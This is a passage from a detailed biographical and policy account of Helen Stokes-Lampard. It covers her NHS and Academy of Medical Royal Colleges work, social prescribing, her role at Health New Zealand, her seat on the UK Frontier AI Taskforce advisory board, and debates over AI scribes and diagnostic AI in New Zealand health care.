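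Other critics thought the problem was the NHS model itself. The Academy replied some months later in *Supporting the NHS model*, calling the argument "misleading and dangerous". It admitted that other systems could provide high-quality care and that the British one did not guarantee it. But it argued that a tax-funded service protects equal access, and that changing the model would probably cost more without improving quality. It also cited a 2022 survey in which 77% of the public said the NHS was crucial to British society. The survey is good evidence that people want to keep the NHS, but it does not show that the NHS works better than the alternatives.

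### GPs and hospitals

In the month it published *Fixing the NHS*, the AoMRC also began a much less confrontational project for NHS England. GPs and hospital doctors have long complained about the work that each side leaves for the other. A hospital may, for example, send a patient back to the GP for a referral that the consultant could have made. NHS England wanted examples only from places that had already reduced this friction with solutions that cost little or nothing.

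The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges held ten focus groups and online forums with more than 200 doctors, managers and patients that autumn. It collected over 50 examples in *General practice and secondary care* (March 2023). In the foreword, Stokes-Lampard wrote that she was seeing more demand in her own surgery than perhaps ever before, and that the Academy's "private mantra" was to be part of the solution and "not just amplify problems".

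One example began when a Cambridge consultant who specialised in older patients got a prepaid mobile so that local GPs could ring him about a frail patient before an emergency developed. Most calls ended with advice, and he could book the other patients into a clinic with an average wait of 2.7 days. In a survey, 96% of the GPs who used the service thought their conversation had helped to avoid an admission. The AoMRC acknowledged that this was hard to verify, because nobody knows which patients would otherwise have been admitted.

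The phone was cheap, but the service grew because the hospital paid for a full-time consultant and gave it clinic space. Even then, there were gaps in cover, and the frailest patients could not use the clinic because they could not travel to it. In Scotland, the government funded a project to set up regular meetings between GPs and hospital doctors. After four years, eight of the 14 health boards had well-established groups, and the best groups had protected funding and administrative support.

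NHS England's *Delivery plan for recovering access to primary care* (2023) came out on 9 May alongside the AoMRC's report, which NHS England recommended to local health boards as "a practical resource". The government also promised to stop hospitals sending patients back to their GPs when one consultant needed to refer them to another. In its *Report on the GP recovery plan* (2023), the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, accepted that the plan included some of the union's recommendations but said the plan did nothing about the "severe inflationary cost pressures" on practices.

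The AoMRC had deliberately left money out of its report, including the "perverse incentives" that many contributors had mentioned. In June 2023, the think tank Policy Exchange estimated that poor working between GPs and hospitals used up at least 15 million GP appointments a year, according to Pulse's *Poor hospital interface ‘wastes 15m GP appointments per year’, warns report*. That is about 4% of the roughly 370 million general practice consultations in 2021. The think tank wanted a new type of doctor who would work across both settings, and clearer local accountability. A GP who read the article objected that somebody would have to replace any GPs who spent part of their week in a hospital. The AoMRC's examples avoided that problem because they involved much smaller changes, but NHS England could not work out from a collection of local successes how many of the 15 million appointments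 they might save.

### Social prescribing

In October 2019, as her term at the RCGP was ending, Stokes-Lampard became the founding chair of the National Academy for Social Prescribing, a post she held throughout her time at the AoMRC. In social prescribing, a GP usually refers the patient to a link worker, who finds out what is wrong in the patient's life and suggests a suitable group or service, such as a walking club for a widower or an advice centre for someone in debt.

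The new body's job was to promote this approach and build research on it. Health New Zealand later described her work there as "establishing an academic foundation for the movement" and forming alliances abroad. That description suggests the movement began before much of the research had been done.

Stokes-Lampard had used the story of Enid, the lonely widow, to argue that a doctor can do little for a patient whose main trouble is not medical. *Fixing the NHS* made this case for social prescribing more broadly. The colleges described the NHS as mainly a "sickness service" organised around single conditions, and suggested that it should sometimes offer social help instead of treatment. They saw lower spending on unnecessary medicine as a welcome by-product.

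It is harder to establish whether social prescribing also saves GPs time. The fall in appointments reported by the Stratford-upon-Avon practice is not enough to show that it does. A fair test would compare referred patients with similar patients who were not referred. It should also count the cost of the link worker and the community group, since a charity that takes over a GP's work has to pay for it. In 2022 the colleges conceded that the evidence of large short-term savings from prevention in general was "limited".

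### NHS England, charities and honours

Stokes-Lampard joined the board of NHS England as a non-executive director in January 2024 and was the board's only GP. She left after nine months, at the end of September, to move to New Zealand, and told Healthcare Leader that she was "so sorry" to go "so soon". The chair, Richard Meddings, singled out her "practical experience in primary care".

She was also a trustee of the cancer charity Macmillan and served on NHS England's genomics board. From 2023 she served on the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce. She was the founding chair of the Dames Commander Society.

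The Learned Society of Wales elected Stokes-Lampard a fellow in 2021. In the 2022 New Year Honours she became a Dame Commander of the Order of the British Empire (DBE) "for services to general practice". She also has an honorary degree from the University of York. The university's profile of her gives no year for the degree, but it describes her as a current member of NHS England's board, so the degree probably dates from 2024.

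### Health New Zealand

In June 2024 Health New Zealand, which had replaced 20 district health boards in 2022, announced that Stokes-Lampard would be its chief medical officer. She was due to start in October but took up the post in November. Nick Baker, the interim chief medical officer, agreed to stay until she arrived.

As chief medical officer, Stokes-Lampard works in a national team of clinical leaders inside the organisation that runs the hospitals and other public health services. The title can mislead British readers, because in England the chief medical officer, as Whitty was during the pandemic, advises the government. Richard Sullivan, the chief clinical officer, announced her appointment.

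She said Health New Zealand's plans and values had "struck a chord" when she decided to apply, and named its health plan, Te Pae Tata, and its aim of Pae Ora, or healthy futures. According to the announcement, these matched her belief in care that treats the whole person and tries to prevent illness, which was also her argument for social prescribing.

She has continued some clinical work alongside the job. A later profile for an RCGP conference describes her as a sessional GP, meaning she is paid for the sessions she works. She was a partner in Lichfield for 22 years but no longer runs a practice.

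## Appointment to the Frontier AI Taskforce and views on AI in health

### The Taskforce and its board

In April 2023 the British government committed an initial £100 million to a new team to work on the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Ian Hogarth became its chair in June. Ministers first presented the money as a way to help the country "adopt the next generation of safe AI", in the words of their September statement to the UK Parliament. On 7 September they renamed the team from the Foundation Model Taskforce to the Frontier AI Taskforce to stress its role in evaluating risk.

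The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published its first progress report the same day and gave two examples of risks. A model that could write software nearly as well as a person might help attackers break into computer systems, and one good at modelling biology might make biological threats worse. The Taskforce wanted a neutral body to test models, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Its parent department employed one frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived. Eleven weeks later, the Taskforce had a team with over 50 years of combined experience, and leading companies had promised it deep access to their models.

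It also announced the first seven members of an advisory board.

| Member | Position in September 2023 |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI do what people intend |
| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | The prime minister's joint representative for that autumn's AI Safety Summit |
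| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency |
| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | GP and former chair of the RCGP and the AoMRC |

Stokes-Lampard was the only member from outside technology and national security. The Taskforce said it wanted a board that could also "speak to critical uses of frontier AI on the frontlines of society". As a practising GP, she could see how conversational AI tools affected everyday diagnosis, and she had long experience of leading the profession. The Taskforce did not mention her dispute with Babylon over GP at Hand or the RCGP's 2019 briefing on AI, although these were her main public record on the subject. Her expertise was also not closely related to the Taskforce's immediate work, and none of the partner organisations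 it announced that day was a medical body.

### The invitation and the conflicting profiles

Stokes-Lampard's invitation came from the prime minister's office, according to HiNZ's *Keynote & Guest Speakers* (2025), the speaker list for a Health Informatics New Zealand conference. An interview with her from the month before has almost the same sentence, so both probably draw on a biography she supplied and count as one source. The account is plausible because Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the Taskforce's director had just come from Downing Street.

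In a statement for the University of Birmingham, Stokes-Lampard said she was "relieved that health and care are being factored into the thinking" about AI. She called its potential for good "remarkable" but said there were "profound risks too", without naming any. She hoped to give "pragmatic insights" into how health and care work and what patients need from AI.

The Taskforce described her as the current chair of the AoMRC, but her term had ended on 28 June, and the university correctly called her the former chair. Hogarth's team may have approached her in the fortnight after he started on 12 June, when she was still chair, which could explain the mistake.

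Later profiles use several names for the Taskforce. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the AI Security Institute in February 2025, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) confirms. In June 2024 Health New Zealand called it the "National Frontier AI Security Institute", a name it never had. HiNZ used "AI Safety Taskforce" and "National AI Safety Institute", and HiNZ's *Dame Helen Stokes-Lampard* (2025) described her as a member of the "UK Prime Minister's AI Safety Taskforce". Some profiles make the more serious error of claiming that her group had "oversight" of the Taskforce. The board gave advice, and ministers answered to Parliament for the Taskforce's work.

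### What the board did

The university expected board members to play "an active role" in areas including safety, the use of AI in public services and its effect on society. When the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the board was to advise the Institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The Institute's remit included risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the remote possibility of humanity losing control of AI. Stokes-Lampard was still on the board in June 2024, according to Health New Zealand. There is no public record of when she left.

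There appear to be no public minutes of the board's meetings either, and no published advice from her. Another government AI body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2023), did publish minutes of its advisory board, naming those who attended, up to the board's last meeting that September, but that board did not include the head of GCHQ. Viscount Camrose, a technology minister, said in May 2024 that the Institute would publish findings where appropriate, given "proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He was speaking of the Institute's research, but the same caution may have kept the board's discussions private.

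The Institute could not make rules for AI in hospitals, whatever Stokes-Lampard advised. Donelan (2023), then technology secretary, explained in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that the Institute was "not a regulator itself" and would not determine government regulation. Stokes-Lampard's appointment shows that the government wanted a doctor's advice, but it does not show whether anyone acted on it.

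### "Just another tool"

Stokes-Lampard's own views are much better documented from her time in New Zealand. Her fullest statement was an interview of 16 April 2025 for the news site eHealthNews.nz, reported in *AI offers unprecedented opportunities in healthcare* (McBeth, 2025). She called AI the "single greatest opportunity for rapid transformation of delivery of care" in living memory. She expected it to help diagnose and manage disease, bring new evidence into practice sooner, and change how health organisations run.

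The two main risks she named were "confabulation", in which a model produces a plausible but false statement, and poor data, which leads to poor results. She said that AI was "just another tool", and that anyone using a blunt or unbalanced tool had to be "very well informed" about its shortcomings. This is slightly at odds with calling AI the greatest opportunity in living memory, but she seems to have meant that clinicians remain responsible for using even a transformative technology well.

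She wanted regulation to depend on the risk to patients. Systems for booking, staff rotas and payroll could be treated like any other software, but diagnostic systems and chatbots needed much higher standards. This division is sensible, though some products will fit both groups, such as a booking system used to decide which patients can wait, which is close to a clinical judgement.

Higher standards also require good tests, and she thought these were lagging behind the technology. She said one reason health services had been slow to use AI was the difficulty of testing it well enough to trust it with clinical work. In 2018 she had objected to the spread of GP at Hand partly because nobody had independently evaluated its safety.

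She said that clinicians had to be accountable for the results of using a product until some outside body could vouch for it. Responsibility might be shared later, as accreditation became common. This rule gives patients someone to hold responsible and discourages doctors from accepting a product's output without question, but it works best where the doctor can check that output. A GP who has just spoken to a patient can correct a bad summary of the conversation, but may have no way of checking why a program classed a scan as normal. Spiekermann (2026), in *Brave New Ward?*, a New Zealand think-tank paper on medical AI, warned that poor use of the technology could leave responsibility for errors unclear.

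Her answer depended heavily on education. She wanted doctors and other health workers to learn what AI can do, where it fails and how it may develop, with more emphasis on "critical thinking, reasoning and analysis". She wanted them to train for a system "20 years in the future, not 20 years in the past". She had said nearly the same thing about the NHS when she took over the AoMRC in 2020.

She also argued that any relationship with an AI is "synthetic" because it comes from programming, and that human connection would "transcend the digital interaction". She offered no evidence for this in the interview, but it fits the rest of her career, including her 2017 speech about Enid, a lonely widow who needed somebody to listen to her.

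### Later talks

Stokes-Lampard spoke about AI and digital health at several conferences after the interview, but reports of what she said are scarce. She was on the programme for the Digital Health AI Summit in Wellington in May 2025. TRANSFORM, a group whose members attended, described discussions of equity, bias and accountability but did not report her talk. HiNZ's *Digital Health Week NZ 2025 Programme* (2025) lists a 15-minute talk by her in Christchurch on 25 November, titled "From possibility to reality: shaping tomorrow's health through leadership and action". No account of that speech seems to be public.

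*AI enters the lab* (McBeth, 2026) reports on her talk to a pathology conference in September 2026. By then she was more concerned with what patients thought. She said they were growing anxious about AI, and described a hospital patient who had tried to sign a consent form refusing any AI involvement in their care. Such a refusal would be hard to honour because, by her account, task-specific AI was already in use at every level of the health system. She thought the patient was really worried about platforms such as ChatGPT processing sensitive health data.

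She also raised the "black box" problem, that nobody can fully follow the reasoning behind an AI's output, and called it a key concern for regulators and health leaders. This also complicates the position she had taken the year before, because it is hard to hold clinicians accountable for reasoning they cannot inspect. In the same talk she promoted genomics, arguing that New Zealand could make a distinctive contribution to the world's genetic data because of its Māori and Pacific populations.

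### The AI scribe in Hawke's Bay

New Zealand had meanwhile begun using AI on a large scale in its emergency departments. An AI scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical notes, referral letters and follow-up summaries for the doctor to check. In 2025 the emergency department in Hawke's Bay tried one made by the Australian company Heidi Health.

Ten clinicians used the AI scribe over two months: four resident doctors, four senior doctors and two nurse practitioners. They saw an average of one extra patient per shift (McBeth, *AI tool boosts ED productivity in Hawke's Bay*, 2025). Benjamin Pearson, the chief medical officer for Hawke's Bay, said that some of the resident doctors and nurse practitioners saw three or four more. Nurse practitioners reported taking proper tea breaks for the first time. After-hours paperwork fell by 81% in an assessment that included a second pilot,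 in Whanganui (RNZ, *AI scribe cuts after-hours admin in hospital EDs, trial finds*, 2025).

These results are encouraging, but with only ten people in the trial, a few enthusiasts can raise the average substantially. If three of them regularly saw three more patients a shift, the other seven together would have seen only one more. The published accounts describe no comparison group, so a change in staffing or in the mix of patients could explain part of the gain. Heidi's local partner also supported the pilot.

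The company said that the time spent on a patient's notes fell from 17 minutes to four, according to RNZ's *AI scribe tool rolled out to emergency departments* (2025), but this figure is harder to interpret. For a clinician who sees eight patients in a shift, that would save about an hour and three-quarters, which ought to leave room for more than one extra patient. Part of the explanation is probably that clinicians used to write many of their notes after the shift, so saving that time lets them go home earlier without shortening the queue.

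Angela Ballantyne, a professor of bioethics at the University of Otago, thought the trial had not been thorough enough for a national rollout. She said it involved eight clinicians, perhaps counting only the doctors. New drugs had to pass set stages of evaluation, she said, but AI tools had no clear regulatory pathway. She told RNZ about a patient who had first noticed a symptom "in the morning". A similar AI scribe wrote "every morning", and the doctor caught the mistake only on a second reading. An error like that could be catastrophic in an emergency department, where several people may rely on the same notes. Ballantyne asked the government to monitor the rollout and publish the results, but she did not want it stopped.

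Kate Allan, who chaired the New Zealand faculty of the emergency doctors' college and had used the AI scribe, thought it could make care safer. Doctors called from one patient to another can lose track of what each has said, and the scribe keeps a record. She agreed that doctors had to check every note, because AI "hallucinates".

In October 2025 the health minister, Simeon Brown, announced 1,000 licences for the scribe, and by March 2026 about 1,250 clinicians were using it across all the country's emergency departments, according to *1250 ED clinicians nationwide using AI-powered scribe* (McBeth, 2026). After a month at Middlemore Hospital in Auckland, 80% of the staff surveyed said the scribe had improved productivity or efficiency. Pearson reported that staff's average self-rated burnout scores in Hawke's Bay had fallen from six out of ten to three.

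McBeth credited the work to HealthX, a Health New Zealand programme led by Sonny Taite, and did not mention Stokes-Lampard. Health New Zealand's chief executive and the minister had told HealthX to deliver a new project every month for six months, according to *Workforce Multiplier*, an article by the conference organiser Brightstar. Each project had to have a clinical champion and pass privacy and clinical governance checks before it expanded. These requirements provide some assurance, though it comes from within the organisation that wants to use the product.

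Research from elsewhere supports the claim that scribes save time, but perhaps not much. *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026), a before-and-after study at several hospitals, found that a scribe reduced the documentation burden. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarised a study in which the time saved was modest and the notes grew longer. Longer notes take more time to check, and under Stokes-Lampard's rule this checking makes the clinician accountable.

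### Will AI outperform doctors?

Ezekiel Emanuel, an American oncologist and writer, made a much bolder forecast at a health summit in New Zealand in 2026. He said AI would "outperform doctors in almost every area" by 2030 at the latest (McBeth, 2026, *AI could transform rural healthcare access in New Zealand, says international expert*). He wanted the country to lead the world in using medical AI, and said several companies were keen to test their systems in real conditions.

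His best argument was that AI could give rural patients expert help at any hour without a journey to the city. Without it, someone who lives hours from a specialist may face a long wait or get no consultation at all. Stokes-Lampard's point that a relationship with an AI is synthetic has less force for these patients, because they may not have a human relationship to lose.

Some evidence supports him. Colby Raley, a Microsoft strategist who spoke at the same pathology conference as Stokes-Lampard, described a study of GPT-4, a model released in 2023. Doctors with access to it reached the right diagnosis about three-quarters of the time, while the model alone scored 92%. Much stronger models have appeared since. If the AI is usually right, a doctor who will take the blame for its mistakes may overrule it too often. Raley also described the opposite failure, in which clinicians who were unsure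 of a diagnosis were too easily swayed by a negative result from the AI. Both findings are a problem for Stokes-Lampard, who relies on a well-informed clinician to correct the tool.

She and Emanuel agree that AI will transform medicine, and she has not publicly disputed his forecast. But Emanuel would try the technology early in New Zealand, while Stokes-Lampard wants rigorous testing before anyone trusts a diagnostic system, and a named clinician responsible for it until then. Emanuel is probably closer to the truth about diagnostic accuracy. However, accuracy does not determine who is responsible when a patient is harmed, and McBeth's report of his speech includes no proposal on that. The Hawke's Bay pilot does not help decide between them because it measured how many patients the clinicians saw, not how well they diagnosed them.

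### Will patients still talk freely?

Ben Gray, a former GP who teaches primary health care at the University of Otago, was worried about the scribe itself. "If my patient doesn't trust me, they won't tell me things," he told RNZ. He said patients had largely not been asked how they felt about scribes and might come to think of "Big Brother listening into all our conversations".

A patient who would normally mention heavy drinking or a violent partner might leave it out because a machine was recording. The scribe's note would match what was said, so the doctor could not find what was missing by checking it. Even Allan, who liked the tool, had met some patients reluctant to give personal information while it was on. She was not concerned about privacy, because the recorded information was deleted after use and not used to train the AI, and every patient could decline.

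Scribes might also improve the relationship. Taite said doctors could spend more time "face to face, eye to eye" with patients instead of typing. Pearson found that clinicians explained more, because the scribe could only record what they were doing if they described it aloud.

Stokes-Lampard shares some of Gray's concern, and her story about the consent form suggests that he was right to expect unease. But in 2025 she said human connection would survive whatever AI did, while Gray thinks an AI in the consulting room can damage the connection between two people. Her explanation of the patient's objection does not resolve his concern either, because a scribe also uses AI to turn a private conversation into text. A patient who fears ChatGPT handling their health data could reasonably object to a scribe as well.

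Dobson, Stowell and Whittaker (2026) argued in *Maintaining patient trust as artificial intelligence's role in healthcare grows* that trust in health institutions and their staff directly affects whether patients use services and how well they do. The published results of the Hawke's Bay pilot cover productivity and staff wellbeing, but not whether patients withheld information. Researchers could begin to find out by asking patients in confidence after their consultations what they had decided not to mention, and comparing answers from consultations with and without the scribe.
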